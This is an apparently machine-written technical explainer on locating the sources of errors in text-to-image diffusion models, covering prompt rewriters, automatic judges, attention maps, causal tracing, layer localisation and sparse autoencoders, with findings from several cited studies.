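Comparing two versions of a system takes more care than measuring one. If the scarf is missing in 30 of 100 pictures before a change and in 20 of 100 after it, with fresh seeds each time, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the change may have done nothing. Reusing the seeds makes the evidence much stronger, because the engineer can compare the pictures pair by pair. Suppose the totals are the same, with 12 seeds failing only before the change and 2 only after it. If the change made no difference,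 each of those 14 seeds would be as likely to fail only before the change as only after it, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

### How automatic judges score pictures

Checking thousands of pictures by hand is tedious, so researchers use other models to evaluate them. An older method uses CLIP to compute a single similarity score between picture and prompt. Chen and colleagues argue that such a score can't establish whether a given object is in the picture. CLIP may also share weaknesses with Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts, and so miss some of its mistakes.

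Chen and colleagues used an object detector, OWL-ViT, instead. They searched each picture for each animal separately, and the detector returned a box and a confidence score. They counted a picture as a mixture if the boxes for two animals overlapped by more than 90%. People then sorted 400 pictures into five categories (both animals, a mixture, first missing, second missing, neither), and the automatic label matched theirs 81% of the time. The overlap rule could wrongly count a cat sitting right in front of a dog as a mixture.

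An accuracy of 81% is tolerable when the model fails on most prompts, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did. It is a serious problem for a good model. Suppose 5% of the pictures are wrong, and the judge misclassifies 10% of the good pictures and 10% of the bad ones. It will flag $0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1=14\%$ of all pictures, and about two thirds of those will be fine. If $q$ is the flagged share, $s$ the share of bad pictures that the judge catches and $f$ the share of good ones it wrongly flags, the true failure rate is

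$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With the numbers above, this recovers $0.04/0.8=5\%$. But somebody has to label a sample by hand to estimate $s$ and $f$, and both may differ between kinds of mistake.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture, are more flexible. For *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) collected answers to roughly 66,560 questions such as "does object A appear in the generated image?". Ten human annotators supplied most of the answers, and OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V supplied 37%. Agreement between the annotators and the model was high.

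A judge can also describe the picture freely. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to describe each picture in detail, then counted words in the descriptions. This avoids suggesting answers to the judge, but a description may omit objects that are in the picture. They checked 150 descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details, though they call the check informal.

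### Reading the rewritten prompt

In a product with a prompt rewriter, the easiest test is to read the rewritten prompt. If the user asked for "red" and the word is missing, the rewriter dropped the colour, and the engineer doesn't need to look for the cause in later stages. If the word is still there, the engineer can run the original and rewritten prompts with the same seeds and compare the images.

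Sheng and colleagues showed how much the rewriter can affect the pictures. They generated 4,800 pictures of dairy and pig farms with DALL·E 3 through its programming interface. Most farmed animals in industrialised countries live indoors, but for the prompt "A dairy farm.", the rewriter added lush grass and grazing cows, and all 100 pictures showed cows on pasture. For pig farms, 99% of the rewritten prompts described pigs roaming outdoors.

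They then added an instruction to use the prompt "AS-IS", without extra detail. The rewriter left the prompt unchanged in all the dairy cases and 99% of the pig cases, and the pictures changed sharply. Now 60% of the dairy pictures showed cows housed indoors (95% interval 50% to 70%), and 96% of the pig pictures showed pigs indoors, on concrete behind metal railings. So the image model could already draw intensive farms. Earlier researchers had predicted pastoral pictures because training sets contain so many outdoor scenes, so without this test the training data would have seemed the likely cause.

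Whether a pasture is a mistake is debatable when the prompt is just "A dairy farm.", because that leaves the setting open. Sheng and colleagues therefore also asked for a picture that "accurately represents the reality" of most farms, which makes a pasture plainly a factual error. With these prompts, 94% of the dairy pictures showed a pasture and 91% of the pig pictures showed pigs outdoors. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026) put the 94% in its headline this November, while noting that DALL·E 3 is no longer ChatGPT's default generator. However, the instruction meant to stop the rewriting of these prompts only made the rewritten text simpler, and outdoor scenes fell to 77% of the dairy pictures and 81% of the pig pictures. The evidence that the rewriter causes the mistake is therefore weaker for these prompts than for the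 simple ones.

Removing the rewriter wouldn't correct the pictures everywhere either:

| Dairy farms in | Cows on pasture, "A dairy farm in …", no rewriting | "A typical dairy farm in …", no rewriting | Actual share with pasture access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 10% | under 3% |
| Germany | 6% | 15% | uncertain, falling |
| New Zealand | 29% | 57% | 99% |

With rewriting, 90% to 100% of the pictures showed pasture in every country, which is badly wrong for the United States and about right for New Zealand. Without rewriting, the image model ranked the countries in the right order but put far too many of New Zealand's cows indoors. The product had two errors in opposite directions, and the rewriting error happened to hide the image model's error in the New Zealand pictures.

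Urman and colleagues found similar problems in newer systems. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted them to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, both without a location and with one of 31 combinations of language and place. They collected the Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 results in March and April 2026.

They measured how far a place changed the rewritten text by turning the versions with and without the place into vectors and computing one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The United States had the lowest average difference in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. Finland reached 0.47. A large difference isn't a fault by itself, since a living room in Finland should look different from one with no place specified.

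They therefore also measured how repetitive the additions were. For each place, they picked the ten most distinctive words that the rewriter had inserted and counted how many of the 280 prompts received at least one. For Swiss and Nordic places, 77% to 96% of the prompts did. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" turned up whatever the prompt was about. The rewriter added pyramids and pharaohs to prompts for Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses to prompts for Mexico.

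Urman and colleagues' overall "flattening" score deserves less weight. It averages this share with the proportion of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. They say that only high values of both indicate flattening, but in an average, one high value can make up for a low one. Values of 0.2 and 0.9 average 0.55, which is higher than the average of two values of 0.5. This is why Switzerland scores near the top.

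To see whether the rewritten text caused the stereotypes in the pictures, researchers gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open models without rewriters, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. With the rewritten prompts, pictures of Australia typically showed kangaroos and the outback, and pictures of the United Kingdom showed pubs and cobblestones. Few such markers appeared with the original prompts. India was an exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, while the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

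This experiment shows that the rewritten text is enough to produce stereotypes in other image models. It doesn't show what GPT-Image's own generator would draw from the original prompt, and the main comparison covered only four English-speaking settings. Across the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the words that were distinctive in descriptions of the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest may have come from the image models or from the judge's choice of words.

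Prompt rewriting can also lower quality in ways unrelated to culture. In an experiment by Berkeley researchers with 1,891 participants, it cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by nearly 58%, according to The Decoder's article *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*.

### Replacing the text vectors

If the denoiser's prompt is correct, the next stage to check is the text encoder. An engineer with access to the weights can change some of the vectors that the encoder passes to the denoiser, then generate the picture again with the same seed.

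Chen and colleagues did this to find out why one of two animals so often disappears. In prompts like "a cat and a dog", the first animal appeared alone in 46% of pictures and the second alone in 20%. When they swapped the names, the animal that now came first had the advantage. In CLIP's encoder, each word's vector can draw only on that word and the ones before it, so the vector at "dog" contains some of "cat", but not the reverse.

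They then masked some of the vectors, so that the denoiser could not use them. In a further test they replaced the second animal's vector with one taken from a prompt that mentions only that animal, "a photo of a dog". The table gives the percentage of pictures with each outcome:

| Outcome | Unchanged | All words masked | First animal masked | Second animal masked | Second animal's vector replaced |
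|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both animals, separate | 12.25 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 7.00 |
| Some mixture | 20.25 | 17.75 | 9.00 | 4.25 | 17.25 |
| Only the first | 46.00 | 33.25 | 3.00 | 89.00 | 44.00 |
| Only the second | 20.00 | 42.00 | 82.00 | 1.75 | 30.25 |
| Neither | 1.50 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 4.50 | 1.50 |

Masking the vectors for every word in the prompt hardly stopped the model from drawing the animals. The denoiser still received the vectors for the end marker and the padding, which come after the words and carry information about them. An engineer who suspects that the word "red" caused a mistake and masks only its vector may therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that the word wasn't responsible.

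Replacing the contaminated vector reduced the first animal's advantage from 2.3:1 to 1.45:1, so the text vectors do influence which animal appears when the other is missing. But pictures with both animals fell from 12.25% to 7%. If contamination were the main reason that animals go missing, removing it should have made these pictures more common. The new vector came from a different sentence and may have fitted badly with the others, or the denoiser may often fail to draw two animals even from good vectors. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute missing objects partly to weak responses in the denoiser's cross-attention.

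Their proposed remedy adjusts the vectors gradually instead of swapping them. For each animal $i$, with vector $\varepsilon_i$ in the prompt and $\varepsilon_{p(i)}$ in a prompt of its own, they minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\min_i\,\text{sim}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_{p(i)})+\text{average of }\text{sim}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)\text{ over the other tokens }j$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. This keeps each animal close to its uncontaminated form and away from the rest of the prompt. They report a 125.42% improvement in balance for Stable Diffusion. Balance compares how often each animal appears *alone*, so a model could score perfectly without ever drawing the two together. They recommend combining the method with others that adjust the picture during denoising.

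### Drawing what an earlier layer encoded

Replacing vectors shows that the encoder's output matters, but not where in the encoder a mistake arose. Toker and colleagues' method, the Diffusion Lens, makes the intermediate stages visible. Normally the denoiser reads the output of the encoder's last layer. They take the output $h^l$ of an earlier layer $l$, pass it through the encoder's final normalisation, and let the denoiser draw from it:

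$$I=\text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}_f(h^{l})\big)$$

The method needs no training. It was applied at every fourth layer, with four seeds per prompt, to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP as its encoder, and to Deep Floyd, which uses the language model T5.

For prompts that Deep Floyd eventually got right, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour around layers 16 to 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. The early layers behaved like an unordered bag of concepts. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud.

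Toker and colleagues analyse failed prompts separately, and for these it is useful to check whether an earlier layer produces the correct image. Suppose the output of layer 20 gives a white bunny in a red scarf, as the prompt asked, and the last layer gives a red bunny. The denoiser can evidently draw the scene, so the fault lies in the last few layers of the encoder. Objects do get lost this way. In 11.9% of Deep Floyd's cases with two nouns, one object appeared at some layer and was later replaced by the other.

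If no layer gives the right picture, the result is harder to interpret, because either the encoder never combined the words correctly or the denoiser can't draw the combination. Trying other wordings can help, since a single one that works shows that the denoiser can draw the scene. Wrong pictures from early layers are only weak evidence that those layers lack the right content. The denoiser learned to use only the last layer's output, so it may fail to draw something that layer 8, for example, does contain.

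The two encoders also handled word order differently. In Stable Diffusion, the first noun in the prompt tended to emerge first. Even when the second noun was grammatically dominant, the first emerged earlier in 54.9% of prompts and the second in 27.9%. In Deep Floyd, the dominant noun usually emerged earlier, regardless of its position. The Stable Diffusion result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that CLIP favours the animal named first. The difference between the models suggests that the same visible mistake may need a different repair in each.

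### Varying guidance and testing the decoder

To check whether guidance has exaggerated a mild mistake, the engineer keeps the prompt and seed and lowers the guidance scale, say from 7 to 3 and then to 1. If red spills onto the fur at 7 but not at 3, lowering the scale may be enough to fix it. The test needs many seeds, because changing the scale alters every step and can produce a different picture. Low guidance also makes the picture follow the prompt less closely, so a scarf that vanishes at scale 1 proves little. The test doesn't apply to some fast models, which run without guidance.

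Many systems also accept a *negative prompt*, a description of what to avoid, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. At guidance scales above 1, this pushes the picture away from the description. This is a better way to ask for a bunny without a scarf. However, a product may also add a negative prompt that the user never sees. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) names negative prompting as one way developers perpetuate narrow standards of beauty. An engineer investigating why a product smooths away scars should therefore look for words such as "ugly" in the negative prompt as well as in the rewritten prompt.

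The decoder can be tested without running the denoiser. The engineer takes a real photograph that contains the troublesome detail, perhaps small lettering on a scarf, compresses it with the encoder and converts it back to pixels with the decoder. Some loss of fine detail is expected from such heavy compression. If the lettering comes back garbled, retraining the denoiser won't help, because even a perfect compressed picture loses the detail. If the lettering survives, the decoder is probably not at fault, although it might still mishandle the denoiser's compressed pictures, which can differ from those made from photographs. Engineers rarely need this test for a missing bunny or a wrong count.

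### What an outsider can test

An outside user of a closed product can't replace its text vectors, change an internal guidance scale or run its decoder alone. Even the rewritten prompt may be unavailable. Urman and colleagues could read it through OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces, but the websites that most people use don't show it. They had also planned to include xAI's system, but the company withdrew access to the rewritten prompts. Where the text is available, an outsider can paste it into an open model, as Urman and colleagues did, or try to instruct the rewriter not to make its changes, as Sheng and colleagues did.

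Filters are easier to notice from outside because the user gets no picture. Urman and colleagues retried each refused prompt up to five times. After these retries, DALL·E 3 had blocked 152 of 8,960 prompts and GPT-Image 105, while Imagen had blocked none. Political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian places were over-represented among the blocked prompts.

Tests by BBC Wales this autumn show how little an outsider may be able to conclude. According to Tech Times UK's *I Don't Know Who That Person Is* (2026), the broadcaster gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, and told them to "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. When given a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

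The tools that edited the faces arguably did what the user asked. The objection is that "normal" shouldn't mean "without scars", and that a product should decline the request or interpret it differently. The refusals probably reflect each company's policy and safeguards more than anything in its image generator. The tests used only one or two photographs per tool, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. Gemini behaved differently from one photograph to another, so a single trial could easily be misleading.

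Tech Times UK also describes a case in which nobody seems to have asked for a change. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, epidermolytic ichthyosis, found that the redness and hard skin on her hands were missing from a photograph of her in a workplace newsletter. Her colleagues had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. Canva, the design company involved, said it doesn't automatically retouch photos and was investigating.

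The cause is unknown, and several stages could have produced the same result. A rewriter might have added a word like "professional", a hidden negative prompt might have excluded blemishes, or the generator might have redrawn her hands from what it had learned about most people's skin. If the tool compresses photographs before editing them, compression alone could have removed fine texture. Canva's engineers, unlike Morgan, could check this in minutes by passing the original photograph through the encoder and decoder.

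## Finding the responsible place in the network with attention maps and causal tracing

If the rewritten prompt still contains "red" and the decoder passes its test, but the bunny's fur still comes out red, the fault lies in the text encoder or the denoiser. Attention maps help the engineer find out where by showing which parts of the picture each word acted on. In causal tracing, the engineer changes the activations of one layer at a time and checks what happens to the picture.

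### Mapping where a word acted

In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer computes a weight for each pair of grid position and text token, so the raw material for a map already exists. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these weights into one map per word. The layers work on grids of different sizes, so their method, DAAM, first enlarges every set of weights to the size of the picture. It then adds them up over all steps $t$, layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:

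$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_{t}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\tilde a_k^{(t,\ell,h)}(x,y)$$

Here $\tilde a_k$ is the enlarged weight that position $(x,y)$ gives to word $k$. To get a sharp outline, DAAM keeps only the positions whose total reaches a set fraction of the map's highest value (0.4 worked best).

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues outlined objects by hand in 100 images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from ordinary captions. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the map and the outline by their combined area. The average for common objects was 64.8%, compared with 20.4% when the whole image is treated as the object and 81% to 84% for networks trained to outline those objects. People rated the maps for verbs and adjectives near "good" and those for numerals closer to "fair", so a map may help less when the model generates four bunnies instead of three.

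Diffusion transformers need a different method. Joint attention updates the text vectors along with the picture, and an engineer can't map a word that is missing from the prompt without adding it, which changes the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get around this in FLUX by adding extra tokens for whatever the engineer wants to look for, such as "fur" and "scarf". These tokens pass through the model's existing layers and draw information from the picture patches and from one another. The patches and the prompt tokens take nothing from them, so the picture stays the same. At each layer, the method compares the attention output $o_i$ at patch $i$ with the output $o_c$ for each concept:

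$$\phi_{ic}=\frac{\exp(o_i\cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(o_i\cdot o_{c'})}$$

It then averages the results over several layers. Helbling and colleagues mixed 4,276 real photographs with noise and fed them to the model. The maps reached an average overlap of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for FLUX's ordinary attention weights and 64.6% for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The gap was wider on a set that included photographs with several kinds of object, where the maps reached 51.4%, the attention weights 27.0% and DAAM 11.0%.

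### Why a map doesn't explain the mistake

Both teams judged their maps by how well they outlined the objects in a picture. If the fur is red by mistake, a good map for "red" will cover the fur, so it mostly shows the engineer what is already visible in the picture.

Attention maps can still help identify pictures that are likely to be wrong. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that named two things. Both appeared in 61% of the pictures when the two were unrelated, such as a cake and a bus, and in 52% when they were of the same kind, such as a giraffe and a zebra. The average overlap between the two words' maps was 22.9% for unrelated things and 46.7% for things of the same kind. When the maps overlapped little, 72% to 78% of the pictures were correct, compared with only 10% to 36% when they overlapped heavily.

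Overlapping attention may have merged the giraffe with the zebra, or the model may have started to draw a single animal, and attention for both words then fell on it. Following the maps over time can help show which came first. The tool in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users compare words at each step and see where two of them compete for the same space. But even if the overlap came first, its cause might be earlier, for instance in text vectors that already mix the two animals.

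The maps for descriptive adjectives often extend beyond the nouns they describe. On average, only about 62% of an adjective's area fell inside its noun's. Tang and colleagues looked into this with the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". They kept all the cross-attention weights from that prompt, replaced "rusty" with "wooden", and generated the picture again. Both the shovel and the shed became wooden. Broad attention let the adjective affect the shed, but the weights were the same in both pictures, so they can't explain why one shed was rusty and the other wooden. That difference came from the value vectors, which the maps don't show.

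Leaving out the value vectors can also make a word look more important than it was. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. Summing over heads loses more detail, because different heads respond to different things. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes a way to score how strongly each head responds to a given visual concept, which would let an engineer look at only the relevant heads.

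Attention maps are least helpful when the model leaves something out of the picture. In *DiffusionPID*, Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024) write that DAAM's maps are noisy and give little information about a concept the model failed to draw. Their alternative compares the denoiser's noise predictions with and without particular words, at many noise levels. For two words, it separates the information unique to each, the information both provide, and the information only the combination provides, as when "baseball" determines which kind of "bat" the model draws. This method measures an effect on the prediction, which is closer to what the engineer needs, but it identifies words and regions of the picture, not layers.

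### Causal tracing

To find out which layers matter, the engineer has to change something inside the network. Causal tracing does this by damaging the prompt and then repairing one layer at a time:

1. Generate a correct picture from the prompt and save the activations of every layer at every step. This is the clean run.
2. Repeat the run with the same seed, but add random noise to the vector for the word of interest, say "red", before the text encoder processes it. The colour should disappear from this corrupted run.
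3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one layer's activations with the saved ones at every step.
4. Measure how far the picture has recovered, then do the same for the next layer.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted this procedure from work on language models. They measured recovery with CLIP's similarity score between the picture and the original caption $c$:

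$$\text{effect of layer }\ell=\big|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}(\ell)},c)-\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corrupted}},c)\,\big|$$

If the score drops from 0.30 in the clean run to 0.20 in the corrupted one, and restoring a layer raises it to 0.28, that layer has recovered 80% of the loss. To set a threshold for a successful recovery, Basu and colleagues had people judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute.

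They traced Stable Diffusion 1.4 using captions about objects, styles, colours and actions, and divided its U-Net into 70 layers of several types. Tracing takes a lot of computation. They wrote 560 captions for colour, so restoring each layer once per caption means generating 39,200 pictures.

In the U-Net, the layers that restored each attribute were scattered. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back an artist's style but not an object, colour or action. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back actions only. A feedforward layer in the first half brought back colour, and a residual block (a group of convolutions) in the same half brought back objects. Each attribute had several such layers, with more in the second half than in the first.

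Cross-attention mattered surprisingly little outside that middle layer, which counts against relying on DAAM, since it records only cross-attention. Basu and colleagues also tried replacing the entire prompt with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored layer. In their examples, restoring a single residual block still brought back the object, so the activations at that point already contained enough information to draw it.

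However, a successful restoration doesn't prove that the layer stores the colour, because its saved activations also contain what earlier layers and steps computed in the clean run. Restoring the denoiser's final output at every step would reproduce the clean picture exactly, even if the last layer only passed the colour along.

The result was much neater in the text encoder. Of its 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer restored the picture, and only at the last token of the words that Basu and colleagues had corrupted. This held for all four attributes. The same state was decisive in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose larger encoder has 46 layers.

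A more basic limit on using causal tracing to correct a mistake is that it needs a correct picture to start from. Basu and colleagues wrote captions for counting but left counting out of the tracing because Stable Diffusion got the numbers wrong even with an intact prompt. If a prompt fails but a slightly different wording works, an engineer could use the working prompt for the clean run and the failing one for the corrupted run. But the two pictures will probably differ in other ways, which makes a recovery harder to interpret.

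Even with a good clean run, a layer that can restore the colour need not be where the natural mistake began.

### When the decisive state disappears

This result did not carry over to newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Neither had a single decisive state in its text encoder. In the U-Net, only about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore the picture, and DeepFloyd had no layer with a strong effect. Basu and colleagues infer that a single decisive state arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. Their results fit this explanation, but only two of the models they tested lacked such a state.

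Their replacement method, LocoGen, withholds information instead of restoring it. For the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", a few neighbouring cross-attention layers receive "a painting" while all the others receive the full prompt. If the style disappears from the picture, those few layers control it. Write $T_i$ for the original prompts and $I_i^{(j,m)}$ for the picture drawn when $m$ layers, starting at layer $j$, receive the neutral version. LocoGen then picks the starting layer that makes the pictures match the original prompts least:

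$$j^*=\arg\min_j\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}\big(T_i,\,I_i^{(j,m)}\big)$$

Basu and colleagues look for the smallest $m$ that lowers the score far enough. For outdated facts, such as who the British monarch is, they supply the correct answer to the chosen layers and look for the *highest* match with it. They try only neighbouring layers to keep the search manageable, since SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers form 54,740 possible sets of three but only 68 runs of three neighbours. LocoGen will therefore miss responsible layers that are far apart.

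| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 layers, from layer 8 | 2 layers, from layer 6 | 2 layers, from layer 6 |
| SDXL | 3 layers, from layer 45 | 5 layers, from layer 15 | from layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | Van Gogh from layer 12, Monet from layer 16 | varies with the prompt | British monarch from layer 6, US president from layer 12 |

In every model except DeepFloyd, the responsible location depended on the kind of attribute, not the particular prompt. An engineer could therefore look up where style enters SDXL, but would have to search DeepFloyd again for each artist.

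It is less certain how completely these layers control an attribute. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, one made with the neutral prompt in the chosen layers and one without, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Of these ratings, 92.58% were above 1, but that includes ratings as low as 2. For facts, 87% of ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 62% for objects and 38% for style. Only 14% of the style ratings were 5, so some of the artist's style apparently survived in most cases.

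LocoGen and the earlier tracing can both be right, even though cross-attention mattered little for style in the tracing. Restoring a layer tests whether it is *sufficient*, while withholding information from it tests whether it is *necessary*. Suppose a style appears only if layers 8 and 9 both receive the artist's name. Restoring either layer alone in a corrupted run then does nothing, but withholding the name from both removes the style. If instead either layer is enough by itself, restoring one brings the style back, but withholding the name from one changes nothing because the other still produces the style. An engineer who uses only one of these tests can easily overlook a layer that matters.

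### Diffusion transformers

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) searched three diffusion transformers for where they store knowledge: PixArt-α with 28 blocks (each a group of attention and feedforward layers), FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. They collected 1,279 concepts in six categories. Artists' styles made up 1,108 of them, and the rest were celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content.

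Their method first ranks the blocks by how much a word adds to the picture in each. For text token $j$ and picture patch $i$, they compute

$$\text{cont}_{ij}=\Big\|\sum_{h}a^{h}_{ij}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\|$$

where the matrix $W^h_o$ converts each head's result into the form that the next layer reads. Unlike an attention map, this includes the value vectors, so a large weight on a tiny vector counts for little. They average the result over patches, prompts and seeds to get one score per block.

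A large contribution may not have a large effect on the finished picture, so they test the ranking by intervention, on prompts that weren't used to produce it. As in LocoGen, they give the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". FLUX updates its text vectors from block to block, so for that model they do a second run with the neutral prompt and copy its text vectors into the chosen blocks. They then use a vision-language model to check whether Batman is in the picture. For artists, they measure stylistic similarity instead.

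SANA concentrated most concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, withholding a concept from the top-ranked blocks removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals.

The number of blocks involved also varied widely within a single category. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks was enough to make about 80% of the styles unrecognisable. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12, or 43% of the model, which seems too spread out to call a location. LocoGen needed only two of 16 cross-attention layers for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the two studies measured removal differently, which may explain part of the gap.

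Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a search over every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the style-similarity score by 0.081, from 0.848 to 0.767. The six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070, and finding them took about one twenty-eighth of the computation. The ranking did slightly worse even though its blocks didn't have to be neighbours, so it is a good shortcut but doesn't always find the most influential set.

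### Using a location to correct a mistake

An engineer who knows where a model handles a concept knows which weights to consider changing, and LocoGen and the method by Zarei and colleagues are both first steps towards such edits. But the localisation studies all looked for where a model handles concepts it draws correctly, and none traced a colour that ended up on the wrong object.

An engineer could adapt LocoGen to look for the layers responsible for the red fur. They would give a few neighbouring layers the prompt "a white bunny in a scarf" and the rest the full prompt, using many seeds for each choice of layers, and look for a set that turns the fur white but leaves the scarf red. If every set that turns the fur white also removes the red from the scarf, the same layers probably colour both, and changing them wholesale would correct the fur but make the scarf wrong.

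Researchers have to repeat the search when the architecture changes, and sometimes when only the text encoder does. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have similar U-Nets but different encoders, and Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found that layer 6 controls objects in 1.5, while layer 8 does in 2.1. Further training seems to matter less. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on Midjourney images, kept the same locations as the original. So a company that has fine-tuned an open model can probably reuse the location published for the original, after a quick check. All of these measurements predate FLUX 3.

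Even the correct layer is only a coarse location, because one layer handles many concepts. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues tried to locate style more precisely in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the 1,280 neurons in the layers that control style by how differently they responded to prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 or 100 removed much of the style, but image quality fell as they switched off more. They suspect that the same neurons also encode other visual attributes, as one would expect if the layer stores its features in superposition.

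## Finding the responsible features with sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

After finding the layer that handles colour, an engineer still has to interpret its activations, which are thousands of numbers that mix many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If one of those features stands for redness and is active on the bunny's fur, the engineer can weaken it and see whether the fur turns white. The engineer can then use *circuit tracing* to look for the earlier features that activated the redness feature.

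### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder works on the activation $x$ at one grid position. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use this version:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x-b))\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b=b+\sum_i z_i f_i$$

The list $z$ has many more entries than $x$, one for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Column $f_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $i$, so $\hat x$ approximates $x$ using at most $k$ directions. Training adjusts both matrices and $b$ to reduce the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

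In the earlier example, red, scarf and bunny are stored in superposition along three directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the autoencoder has learned exactly those directions, with $k=2$ and $b=0$. If only red is present, ReLU removes the interference and the reconstruction is exact. If red and scarf are both present, the activation is $(0.5,0.87)$. The encoder picks out the right two features but gives each a value of 0.5 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is $(0.25,0.43)$, half the original activation. Real layers have less interference, but their reconstructions also have some error.

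Training uses no labels. Limiting the number of active features encourages the autoencoder to give each common component of the activations its own direction, but these components need not match concepts people have words for.

Tinaz and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using pictures from 200,000 prompts. They recorded what three cross-attention blocks in and around the bottleneck added to the activations, and trained a separate autoencoder for each block at the beginning, middle and end of the 50 denoising steps.

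### Naming features from pictures

The autoencoder's features come without labels. To label one, researchers generate many pictures, record where the feature is active and check what those places have in common.

Tinaz and colleagues name features using vision software that detects and outlines the objects in each picture. They give a feature an object's name if the area where the feature is active overlaps enough with the object's outline. They decided against having a language model summarise the pictures, because its weaknesses in counting and spatial reasoning would affect the names. However, object names suit a feature for scarves better than one for redness, which may be active on apples, cars and stop signs.

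In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave it pictures with the areas where a feature or neuron was active painted blue, and it wrote an explanation of what they had in common. It then classified further pictures, one at a time, by whether they fitted the explanation. By this test, the autoencoder's features were generally easier to explain than individual neurons in the same layer, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Shabalin and colleagues warn that the procedure may favour simple properties such as colour.

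A third approach skips names and searches by text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, collect the 64 image patches that activate a feature most, each from a different picture. They pass the patches through SigLIP 2, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, and average the results:

$$v_i=\nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64}a_{ij}\;\nu\big(E_V(P_{ij})\big)\Big)$$

Here $E_V(P_{ij})$ is the vector for patch $j$ of feature $i$, $a_{ij}$ is how active the feature was there, and $\nu$ scales a vector to length one. An engineer can type "red scarf" and get the feature whose average lies closest to the text's vector $t$. That feature might represent scarves in general, so a *contrastive* search subtracts the vector for "scarf" first:

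$$i^\star=\arg\max_i\;\big(t(\text{“red scarf”})-t(\text{“scarf”})\big)\cdot v_i$$

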